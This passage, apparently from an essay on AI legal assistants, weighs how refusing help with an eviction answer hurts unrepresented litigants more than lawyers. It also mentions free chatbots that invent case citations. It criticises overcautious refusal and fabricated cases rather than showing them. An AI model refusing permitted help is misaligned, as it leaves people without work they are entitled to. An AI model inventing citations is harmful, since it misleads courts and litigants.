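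That could happen with people who have no lawyer, because they have fewer good alternatives. If a careful assistant refuses to help Mr Haddad with his eviction answer, he may turn to a free chatbot that invents cases, or file nothing. A litigator with a Westlaw subscription loses a few minutes when an assistant declines to cite *Teller*. Developers can keep most users if the assistant is strict about what goes into the draft but helps readily with everything else, including search terms, unconfirmed leads and a quick clean copy.
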